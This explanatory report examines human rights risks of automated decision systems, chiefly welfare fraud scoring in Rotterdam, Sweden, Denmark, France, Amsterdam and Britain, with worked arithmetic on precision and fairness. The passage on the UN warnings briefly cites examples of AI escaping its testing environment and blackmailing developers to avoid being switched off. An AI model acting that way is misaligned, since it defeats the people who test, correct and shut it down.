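# Human rights risks of AI systems: equality, privacy, public debate and access to essential services

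## Which rights are at stake and where automated systems affect them

Governments and companies increasingly use software to decide whose benefit claim to investigate, who gets a loan, whether a face on camera belongs to a wanted person, and which posts a million users see first. A decision is automated when software makes it or largely settles it before a human acts. The human rights risks of AI are the ways these decisions, and the data collection behind them, can deny people their rights under international law. Some of this software is AI in the current sense, meaning models that learn from data or generate text. Much of it is older and simpler, and several of the most damaging systems on record used no machine learning.

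### The UN warning of 2026

On 6 October 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that AI could one day cut entire populations off from communication, clean water, heating and financial services "at the click of a ..." (Puri, 2026, *UN Chief Warns AI Could Cut Entire Populations Off From Water, Heating*). He also saw a threat to privacy, equality and public debate, and asked for mandatory safeguards, independent oversight and stronger accountability.

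The sentence about the button describes a possibility without specifying who would click it. It could refer to a hacker with an AI tool, an AI agent that its operators no longer control, a faulty control system at a water company, or a government that decides to disconnect a province. These four cases need quite different remedies, and how plausible each is depends on how utilities run their networks.

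Türk's earlier statements are only slightly more specific. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body for rights, that unchecked advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". *UN: Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat* (Raja, 2026) gives the examples of AI that escapes its testing environment and AI that blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. Türk's office supplied a more practical list of disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems, according to *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'* (Farge). In an open letter to countries and AI developers on 14 September, Türk said that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). He also named life, food, privacy, health and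 security as rights under threat (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026).

The UN rights chief has also criticised the concentration of power over AI. In the September speech he complained that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI", and in November a Euronews headline reported him as saying that AI was being run in a "medieval" way (*AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief*, 2026). At a summit in India in February, he warned about AI that deepens inequality and amplifies bias, according to Sharma's summary in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (2026).

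Individual households have already lost benefits, bank accounts and electricity through routine decisions that few others noticed. Most of the evidence is about these individual losses rather than the mass cut-offs that people fear.

### The rights, and where they come from

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, both UN treaties of 1966, set out most of the rights at stake.

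Equality applies to all the other rights. Article 26 of the civil and political covenant entitles everyone to equal protection of the law without discrimination, and Article 2 of each covenant bans discrimination in every right that covenant protects. The ban also covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. This matters a great deal for software, which is seldom explicitly programmed to treat women or migrants worse.

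Article 17 of the same covenant bars states from interfering arbitrarily or unlawfully with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Article 19 protects expression, including the freedom to seek and receive information. Article 25 protects the rights to vote, stand for office and take part in public affairs.

The economic and social covenant contains the right to social security (Article 9) and the right to an adequate standard of living, including food, clothing and housing (Article 11). It does not mention water, but in 2002 the committee of experts that monitors the covenant derived a right to water from Article 11 and Article 12, which concerns health. In 1991 the same committee had listed energy for cooking, heating and lighting among the things that make housing adequate, so the right to housing covers heat and electricity.

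Article 2(3) of the civil and political covenant sets out the right to an effective remedy, meaning a real chance to have a violation examined and put right. The economic and social covenant has no matching clause, but its committee expects states to provide remedies.

Neither covenant includes a right to a bank account, but many other rights now depend on having one. A pensioner whose bank closes her account may have nowhere to receive her pension (social security) and no practical way to pay the rent or the electricity bill (standard of living). A worker may be unable to collect wages. Transaction records raise privacy issues because they show what a person reads, whom she supports and which clinic she visits. Equality rules apply when a bank refuses some groups more readily than others. The UN convention on discrimination against women, for instance, requires states to ensure that women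 have the same right to loans, mortgages and credit as men. A person who challenges a bank's decision under human rights law therefore usually has to base the argument on what the account was used for.

Human rights treaties bind only the states that ratify them. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, named China and the United States as home to the companies at the forefront of AI, and each has ratified only one of the two main covenants. The United States has not ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, so a family in Detroit that loses its water cannot rely on Article 11, which protects the right to an adequate standard of living. China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so a blogger in Shanghai whose posts disappear cannot rely on Article 19, which protects freedom of expression.

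### Who owes what

Lawyers divide a state's human rights obligations into three duties. The duty to respect requires the state itself not to interfere with a right without justification. For example, a public water utility must not cut off a family because of a billing error. The duty to protect requires the state to prevent such interference by others, for example by regulating a private utility that disconnects customers automatically. The duty to fulfil requires the state to act so that people can enjoy the right in practice, perhaps by laying pipes or subsidising the bills of those who cannot pay.

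The UN human rights office (OHCHR) applies all three to every stage of AI, including design, development, procurement, sale, deployment and operation, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. Procurement is a weak point because public agencies often buy their systems from private firms, under purchasing rules that may lack strong human rights standards. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports that the office singled out this gap. In a 2025 report on AI procurement, a UN working group on business and human rights called the uptake of AI by states and businesses rapid and "mainly unregulated".

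Companies have not signed the covenants, but the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give every company a responsibility to respect rights. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm, try to prevent harm linked to its products, and help repair harm it has caused. The main tool is due diligence, in which the company looks for the effects its business may have on people, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and reports on it.

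The principles are not a treaty, and nobody can sue under them directly. They have legal effect when national courts or legislators adopt similar standards. Türk has pointed to recent rulings in Colombia, Thailand, Brazil, the United States and the United Kingdom that a company can be held responsible for abuses tied to its operations, its suppliers or its treatment of the environment (UN News, 2025). For the most advanced AI, he does not want to wait for such standards to be adopted. In his September letter, he welcomed the industry's safety proposals but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", and he wrote that states hosting the leading companies have a particular obligation to hold them to account, Global Issues reported. This applies the states' duty to protect to a handful of firms. He asked for compulsory reporting of serious incidents, verification of the models'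 capabilities, and legally required human rights due diligence.

### When a limit becomes a violation

A state can limit a right without violating it. Police who read a suspect's messages under a judge's warrant interfere with his privacy, but they don't violate his right to it if the law is sound. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no limits. Interference with most other rights must have a basis in law and be proportionate, meaning suited to a legitimate aim, necessary for that aim, and not excessive.

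In a hypothetical case, a city pays housing benefit to 50,000 people and suspects that some of them claim at two addresses. It proposes using software to read a year of every claimant's bank transactions.

Stopping double claims is a legitimate aim, and the plan is suited to it because bank records would expose some of them. But the plan is not necessary, because the city could find the same people by comparing its list of claimants with those of neighbouring cities, without seeing anyone's purchases. It is probably also excessive, since the software would go through the pharmacy bills and church donations of tens of thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything. Comparing lists is much more likely to be justified, provided that the city asks people for an explanation before it stops their payments, since names and addresses do get mixed up.

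States undertake to realise economic and social rights progressively, within their available resources, so a country that cannot yet house everyone is not automatically in breach. But the ban on discrimination applies at once, and states need a strong justification for taking away something people already have, including when they use software to cut existing benefits.

### Five kinds of system

To work out what went wrong in a given case, it helps more to ask what goes into a system and what comes out than to call it "AI", which is too loose a term.

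| Kind of system | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Facts about a case, such as income and household size, and conditions that a person wrote | A decision, always the same for the same facts: pay, refuse, issue a debt notice |
| Risk score | Facts about a person, weighted by a model that usually learned from past cases | A number that predicts an outcome such as fraud or default |
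| Identity match | A face, fingerprint or name, and stored records to compare it with | "Match" or "no match", often based on a similarity score |
| Ranking system | Posts, adverts or applicants, and often data about the viewer's past behaviour | An order, in which the items at the bottom go largely unseen |
| Generative model | A prompt, perhaps with documents or images | New text, images or sound, or an action if other software carries out the output |

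Fixed rules, risk scores and generative models go wrong in different ways. A fixed rule based on a bad assumption gives the wrong result for everyone whose circumstances don't fit it, which can mean thousands of people in one night, but anyone who can read the rule can find the fault. A risk score estimates likelihood, so even a well-made one is wrong about some individuals, and the reason for a particular score can be hard to reconstruct. A generative model may state something false about a real person in fluent prose, with nothing in the wording to show that it is invented.

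Administrations combine these systems. An identity match may link a tax record to a benefit record, a fixed rule turn the difference into a debt, and a generative model draft the letter. An error in the match carries through to the debt and the letter unless someone stops it. Human review is supposed to do this, but it is meaningful only if the reviewer has both the authority and the information to change what the system proposes, and a clerk who sees a red flag without the reasons for it has neither.

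### False positives, false negatives and thresholds

A false positive is a person a system wrongly flags as having the trait it looks for, such as an honest claimant marked as a likely fraudster. A false negative is a person with the trait whom the system misses. With a risk score, the balance between the two depends on the threshold, the score above which the agency flags, refuses or investigates someone.

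Suppose an agency scores 1,000 claimants from 0 to 100 for fraud risk, and 20 of them are committing fraud. With a threshold of 80, it flags 30 people, 12 of them fraudsters, which means 18 false positives and 8 false negatives. Officials who find 8 missed cases too many lower the threshold to 60. They now flag 150 people and catch 18 of the 20 fraudsters, but the number of innocent people under investigation rises from 18 to 132. The model is the same in both cases. Officials decide who bears its mistakes when they set the threshold, and this kind of policy choice often looks like a technical setting.

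Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm depends on how a system is used. In fraud detection, people are mostly harmed by false positives. At a food aid counter with a fingerprint reader, false negatives are more harmful, because a woman whose identity the system fails to recognise goes home without food. In a police search, false positives are more dangerous because they direct officers to the wrong person. Knowing that a system is "accurate 99% of the time" is therefore of little use in judging its effect on rights without also knowing which errors make up the other 1% and what happens to the people affected.

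Ranking systems and generative models fit these terms less well. A news feed has no single correct order, so nobody can simply count the misplaced posts.

### Harm to groups, and harm that accumulates

Counting errors also means looking at people one at a time, and the High Commissioner's report of 18 June 2026 to the Human Rights Council is largely about harm that this misses. AI systems collect and process data on a scale that produces "group-based, systemic, and cumulative harms", according to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. Its examples include discrimination that systems embed and amplify, mass surveillance that discourages people from exercising their rights collectively, closer monitoring at work, and automated decisions that have become normal in public administration, policing and the military.

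Harm to a group can be invisible to each of its members. A woman refused a loan cannot tell from the letter that the lender refuses women in her district twice as often as men. Seeing that requires the figures for all applicants, which usually only the lender has. Cumulative harm is also hard to see, because each step may be small and even defensible, and no single office is responsible for the total. For example, a delayed payment may lead to a late fee and then a lower credit score. The UN office adds that automation can make errors progressively harder to detect and correct, and it wants checks that also capture the combined effects of several AI agents.

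The office's central recommendation is that states continuously assess the effects on human rights, from design and training data through to monitoring and remedies, because a single check before launch cannot catch problems that build up afterwards. Where states cannot effectively reduce serious risks, they should refrain from using the system or prohibit it. The office names law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and military uses as areas where this applies. The inclusion of welfare is surprising because most governments treat benefit software as routine office software.

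The report is a legal study of states' obligations, so investigators can use it to decide where to look, but it doesn't establish how many people these systems have harmed. Finding that out requires access to the systems, and the office asks for a right to contest AI-assisted decisions and an end to excessive trade-secret claims that keep people from seeing how a system reached its result.

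## How fraud scores put innocent people under suspicion

Welfare agencies cannot investigate everyone they pay, so they can pick claimants at random, follow up tips, or give every claimant a risk score and investigate those who score highest. Several European agencies have used risk scores for years, producing them with statistical models rather than generative AI. A high score leads officials to suspect a person of cheating but doesn't establish that they cheated, and most of the people flagged can be innocent even when the model works well.

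### How a fraud model works

Rotterdam gives the clearest view of such a model because the city gave its own to journalists. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED analysed it in 2023, and *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the technical work.

Rotterdam built its training data from old case files, labelling each person it had investigated "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The model therefore learned only from people the city had chosen to investigate, some at random, some after anonymous tips and some in themed campaigns against particular groups. About half the people in the training data had the fraud label, compared with roughly 21% of those the city investigated at random. The data included only 52 claimants under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age became by far the most influential input, and the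 younger a person was, the higher the score.

Rotterdam's model used 315 facts about each person, called features, including age, sex, neighbourhood, languages, roommates and the length of the person's last relationship. Some were caseworkers' subjective comments, including comments on physical appearance.

The model consisted of 500 decision trees, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree ran up to nine checks on a person's data, such as whether the person was a woman, and the results determined the tree's value. The software then combined these values into a score between 0 and 1.

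Rotterdam officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by fraud score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. Such a cutoff depends largely on how many investigations a city can carry out. Even if every recipient had been honest, the city would still have selected about 1,000 of them for investigation.

Some of those people had to produce bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly sifted through their laundry and counted their toothbrushes, presumably to work out who lived there.

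### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision, the share of flagged people who are fraudsters, follows from three numbers: the base rate (the share of all claimants who commit fraud), the sensitivity (the share of fraudsters the model flags) and the specificity (the share of honest claimants it does not flag).

Suppose 2% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and an agency investigates everyone flagged by a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The model flags 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudsters, but it also flags 9,800 of the 98,000 honest claimants. Its precision is therefore about 14%, and about six in seven of the 11,400 people under investigation have done nothing wrong.

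In general:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

With the numbers above, that is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), or 0.14.

This model catches four in five fraudsters, and its flags are right seven times as often as random picks would be. But honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 20% of claimants were committing fraud, about two thirds of the people the same model flagged would be fraudsters.

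A higher threshold improves precision but lets more fraudsters through. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the other rows use invented but plausible values for the same model.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fraudsters flagged | Fraudsters missed | Honest people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 75% | 1,900 | 100 | 24,500 | 7% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 1,600 | 400 | 9,800 | 14% |
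| High | 50% | 98% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,960 | 34% |

Even at the high threshold, two flags in three are wrong.

Whether 2% is a realistic base rate depends on what an agency counts. The Pulitzer Center gives estimates of fraud at 0.39% of benefits paid in France and 0.2% in the Netherlands, but those are shares of money, and the formula uses a share of people. Rotterdam's 21% is a share of people, but it covers any "illegality", which can mean failing to report a change in one's finances or living situation. France's family benefits fund found that 18% of a random sample had received at least €600 too much over at least six months, and many of those overpayments were honest mistakes. The same list of people can therefore look fairly accurate if it is meant to identify errors and very inaccurate if it is meant to identify fraud.

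### Rotterdam, Sweden, Denmark and France

Braun and colleagues ran Rotterdam's model on altered copies of the training data to see whom it rated as high risk. In one copy everyone spoke poor Dutch and in another everyone spoke it well, with all else unchanged. People were 2.2 times as likely to be rated high risk when they spoke poor Dutch. In a similar test on sex, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get that rating. When the journalists combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

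These tests show how the model scored people, but not whether the scores were accurate. The city withheld the fraud labels, so the journalists could not check whether the groups with high scores had broken the rules more often.

Rotterdam paused its fraud model in 2021. According to a WIRED story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, external auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked biasing the results. At the time, the Netherlands was still dealing with its childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk model had helped select parents for investigation. Rotterdam had already changed its model's variables four times, and it later acknowledged that language was an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. When the story came out, the city was designing a replacement and would not share details. Lighthouse Reports'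 *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes that city's attempt.

There is direct evidence of wrong flags in Sweden. Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained data on more than 6,000 people whom the social insurance agency's model had flagged in 2017. The model disproportionately flagged women, migrants, low earners and people without a degree. Innocent people in these groups were also more likely to be flagged than other innocent people. Computer Weekly reported that the reporters could test this only because a government inspectorate had earlier requested the same figures, and that the reporters complained the agency had not been fully transparent. The data were seven years old by then, so they describe an earlier period of the model's use. Sweden's data protection authority took up the matter in June 2025, and the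 agency has since stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, can combine an unusually large amount of data. It has gone from using three state databases to nine, according to the Pulitzer Center, and they cover taxes, homes, cars, relationships, employers, travel and citizenship. Several machine learning models search this data for people who may be cheating. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) lists the focus on "unusual" households and ties abroad among its main concerns. Such a model may flag a couple who live apart for work, or a pensioner who spends months with family in another country.

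Amnesty concluded that the agency *risks* discriminating against disabled people, migrants, refugees and people on low incomes. This is a weaker claim than the Swedish one, which rests on a count of people wrongly flagged. GIJN's *How We Did It* notes that the Danish authorities disputed parts of the findings. Amnesty also suggested that the system amounts to social scoring, which the EU's AI Act prohibits. Amnesty's findings describe the system as it was in 2024.

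The French system is by far the largest. Each month the family benefits fund, Cnaf, calculates more than 13 million scores from the data of over 32 million people, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that has led the opposition to the scores. The group says that having a low income, being unemployed and receiving disability benefits all raised the scores.

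On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system, arguing that it violates equality and privacy. Agnès Callamard, Amnesty International's secretary general, said in the group's *France* (2024) that the model treats disabled people, single parents and the poor with suspicion from the outset. In October 2025, the French rights ombudsman sent the court an opinion that, according to La Quadrature, confirmed the discrimination. Ten more organisations had joined by January 2026, and they expected a public hearing that spring.

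In the meantime Cnaf replaced the model. The new one has been in use since January 2026, and Cnaf has published a description of it, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). The new model is far simpler than Rotterdam's. The version for payments made before a recent reform of income reporting uses 17 variables in a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. Cnaf trained it on 12,000 randomly chosen files, so it did not learn only from people investigators already distrusted. Cnaf left out nationality, sex and address. It initially allowed variables linked to disability benefits, but they were dropped because they added too little to the prediction.

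Poverty still raises the score. Households that receive the minimum income or the in-work benefit get more points, and households that earn more than one and a half times the minimum wage get fewer. Cnaf's rule is to keep a sensitive variable only if benefit law explains its link with overpayments. This reasoning has some merit, because both benefits depend on quarterly income declarations, which give people more chances to make a mistake. That explains why poor households are overpaid more often, but it does not settle whether a state may investigate people because its own complicated rules make them more likely to be overpaid.

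The claimants say the new model has not solved the problem. In a February brief to the court, La Quadrature du Net (2026) relied on an internal Cnaf study of both the old and new models. The group says the study acknowledged discriminatory effects. In April, the ombudsman also criticised the wider practice. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (Défenseur des droits, 2026) objects to excessive checks on some categories of people, loose justification for treating them differently, and poor evaluation of how automation affects them.

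### What an investigation costs someone who is cleared

A wrong flag can harm a claimant even if the investigator discovers the mistake, because discovering it means looking into the claimant's life. In France this can involve the police. A former inspector told La Quadrature du Net (2026) that colleagues on home visits may note the number plates of cars parked outside and ask the police who owns them, to test whether a claimant, usually a woman, really lives alone. Inspectors also ask what police files contain about a person, he said, and those files can include what she told officers when she was the victim of a crime.

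People who went through such checks in Denmark compared the experience to "sitting at the end of a gun", according to Amnesty International. Fear is understandable even for someone with nothing to hide, because recipients seldom know what prompted a check and small errors can have serious consequences. In Rotterdam, such errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and even the loss of all support. If an agency withholds payments during a check, a claimant who is cleared after six weeks eventually receives the money but may have been unable to pay the rent in the meantime.

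A household that has been cleared can be flagged again if its circumstances stay the same and the minimum interval between checks has passed. Cnaf's new model leaves out information about earlier checks, which protects people with an old error on file but also means that a clean result does not lower anyone's score. Cnaf planned to lengthen the interval from 12 or 18 months to 24 in March 2026. This modest change probably helps wrongly flagged people more than much of the work on the formula.

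Checks sometimes help claimants. In 2024, the state owed claimants a quarter of the money that French checks corrected. The scoring model, however, is designed to find only overpayments. Cnaf, the French family benefits agency, justifies this by noting that only 10% of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60% of overpayments.

### Do scores beat random checks and tips?

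Agencies defend scoring by arguing that a score only selects cases for a human to check, and that it selects them better than the alternatives. Cnaf says its model looks for errors rather than fraud and only helps staff set priorities. Rotterdam argued that finding a mistake early spares the claimant a larger debt later.

The score alone does not establish fraud in any of these systems. But reading someone's bank statements or searching her bathroom already interferes with her privacy, so selecting her for investigation needs its own justification, whatever the investigator concludes.

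Random checks in Rotterdam found some irregularity in about 21% of cases, and the city's own evaluation found its fraud model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means the hit rate was 1.5 times as high, about 315 of every 1,000 people flagged had broken a rule and 685 had not, compared with 210 rule-breakers in every 1,000 people picked at random. At the same base rate, a hypothetical model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have been right about 68% of the people it flagged. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance curve for Braun and colleagues, called the Rotterdam model "essentially random guessing". That is slightly harsh, but an extra 105 cases per 1,000 is a small gain for a model that used 315 variables about people's private lives.

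In France, scores triggered 166,000 checks in 2024. These made up about 6% of the checks that staff carried out but turned up 26% of all detected fraud, roughly four times their share. They were less than 1% of all checks, but that figure makes scoring look more effective than it was, because 92% of all checks were automatic corrections from data exchanges with other agencies. Part of the advantage may come from the method of checking, because scored cases accounted for 46% of home visits and other on-site checks, which are more thorough than a look at documents.

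Even so, staff classed only 7% of the scored checks as fraud, and about 154,000 ended without such a finding. Many of these will have uncovered honest overpayments, which the model is built to predict, and some fraud is hard to prove because officials must show intent. The 7% cannot be compared directly with the 18% of random files that had a large, lasting overpayment, but it does mean that a person singled out by the French score was very unlikely to be a proven fraudster. In April 2026, Cnaf reported that detected fraud rose from €449.2 million in 2024 to €508.8 million in 2025, but these totals cover every method of detection and predate the new model.

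As an alternative to fraud scores, tips protect people's rights less well than random checks do. According to La Quadrature du Net, French police request several thousand benefit checks a year and need give no reason beyond suspicion. The group has also documented checks on protesters after their arrest at a demonstration. A score at least applies the same formula to everyone, but the Rotterdam and French figures don't show whether it also finds more cases than tips do.

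A score that beats chance leads to fewer investigations of innocent people than the same number of random checks would. The case for random checks is that they spread the burden over all claimants, while a score places it repeatedly on the young, the poor or those with weak Dutch. On the figures above, Rotterdam would have needed about 1,500 random investigations to find what its model found in 1,000. The extra investigations would have taken more staff time and put 500 more households under investigation, but these drawbacks are not large enough to dismiss random selection.

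A working group of Cnaf's own ethics advisers concluded in November 2025 that the fund would find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks. Its notes record that the Council of Europe has urged agencies since 2017 to abandon targeting models, which implies choosing whom to check at random, or at least justifying targeting very rigorously (Cnaf (2025)).

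## How models disadvantage some groups

Rotterdam's fraud score rated migrants and mothers as riskier, although no official had written a rule against either group. Unequal treatment can come from inputs that stand in for a protected trait, training labels that measure the wrong thing, too little data on some group, or staff who act on the same score differently for different people. Removing nationality from the data does little to address any of these causes.

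### Four routes to unequal treatment

Fluency in Dutch was an easy proxy to spot, but some proxies are combinations of several inputs. A model that never receives a person's nationality may still receive their number of past addresses, the date of their first local record and their type of rental contract. Each is only loosely linked to having moved from abroad, but together they can identify migrants quite well. Developers can check for this by training a second model to predict nationality from the main model's inputs. If it predicts well, the main model can still sort people by nationality, whether or not anyone intended that.

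A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it is often a convenient substitute for what an institution actually cares about. In a classic case from the 2010s, US health systems chose patients for extra help with complex illnesses using a commercial statistical model that predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But less money was spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so the model scored them too low and passed over sick people who needed help, an error known as a false negative. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving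 extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined costs with health, the disparity fell by 84%.

A model trained on few examples of a small group can mistake coincidences for patterns and make more errors about that group. These errors barely affect overall accuracy. Suppose a model makes correct predictions for 90% of the 9,900 people in a majority and 50% of the 100 people in a minority. Its overall accuracy is 89.6%, and an official who sees only that figure will not notice that the model is no more accurate than a coin toss for the minority.

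Staff can also produce unequal results from a sound score by treating flagged people differently. An officer may phone one flagged applicant to ask for a missing payslip but send an investigator to another. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score and a recommendation. Judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

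### Why a score cannot be fair by every measure

Even if an agency avoids all four problems, its model may wrongly flag a larger share of the innocent people in one group than in another, for a purely arithmetical reason.

The best-known dispute about this concerned COMPAS, a statistical score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both claims were correct, using records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. In those records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended.

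Her argument takes a few lines. In a group with base rate p, the share of people whom the model flags correctly is p × (1 − false negative rate). For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the innocent share of the group, 1 − p, gives:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

A model might have 60% precision and a 30% false negative rate in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 20%, so the model correctly flags 140 of the 200 people with the trait and wrongly flags about 93 of the other 800, a false positive rate of about 12%. In the second, the base rate is 40%, so it correctly flags 280 of 400 and wrongly flags about 187 of the other 600, or about 31%. Flagged people are equally likely to have the trait in both groups, and the model misses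 the same share of real cases, but people without the trait are more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged in the second group.

So when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot have equal precision, equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates at once. An agency could equalize the false positive rates by using a higher threshold for the second group, but it would miss more real cases there, and flags would no longer be equally likely to be correct in both groups. A claim that a model is "fair" is therefore incomplete until the model's owner says which of these measures is equal across groups.

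The relation does not justify every gap an agency finds. If precision rises to 90% in the example, the false positive rates fall to about 2% and 5%, so a better model leaves far less inequality between the groups. The relation also does not show that the base rates are accurate. Records like Broward County's count only the reoffending that police detected, and a group that officials check more often will appear to break more rules. Chouldechova also points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Whether equal precision matters more than equal false positive rates depends on what happens to the people flagged.

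### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to settle these questions in advance. In 2019, it began designing Smart Check, a statistical model for screening new welfare applications. Under the existing procedure, caseworkers sent suspicious applications to investigators, who found no evidence of wrongdoing in more than half of them. The city wanted fewer investigations with a higher success rate, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw gained access to the system and reported on it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

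The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a separate contribution for each fact and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. One employee there checked whether the flag made sense and another investigated, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the public register of algorithms. A third employee, in the income department, made the final decision.

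The training data had weaknesses from the start. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, and the city admitted that the labelling was partly subjective. The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

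The results for the first model show how much depends on the choice of measure. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures from the city:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of innocent applicants wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
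| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged applicants without Dutch nationality on the first three measures. It disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47% of the Dutch applicants had the "investigation worthy" label, so Chouldechova's relation applies.

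Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model failed to meet that standard. It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

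To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among applicants labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. Among applicants labelled as needing no investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between migrants' typical circumstances and suspicion. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. Reweighting adds no information about applicants. Better information can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

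In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. The threshold for flagging was probably too low, as one would expect when half the training cases were suspicious but few real applications are. That would explain the number of flags but not the reversal. Since the pilot was small, chance may have played some part.

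The project's manager wanted another 12 months, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city put the project's cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

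### Britain's check on its own model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reached a different conclusion about a system in use. Its statistical model scores the risk of requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Advances are early payments for new claimants who cannot wait for their first regular payment. The model sends high-risk requests to staff, who approve or refuse them.

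DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred each group with how often staff then refused the request. The department treated a refusal as proof that the referral was correct. A ratio of 1 means the group's rate is the same as the comparison group's.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
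| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

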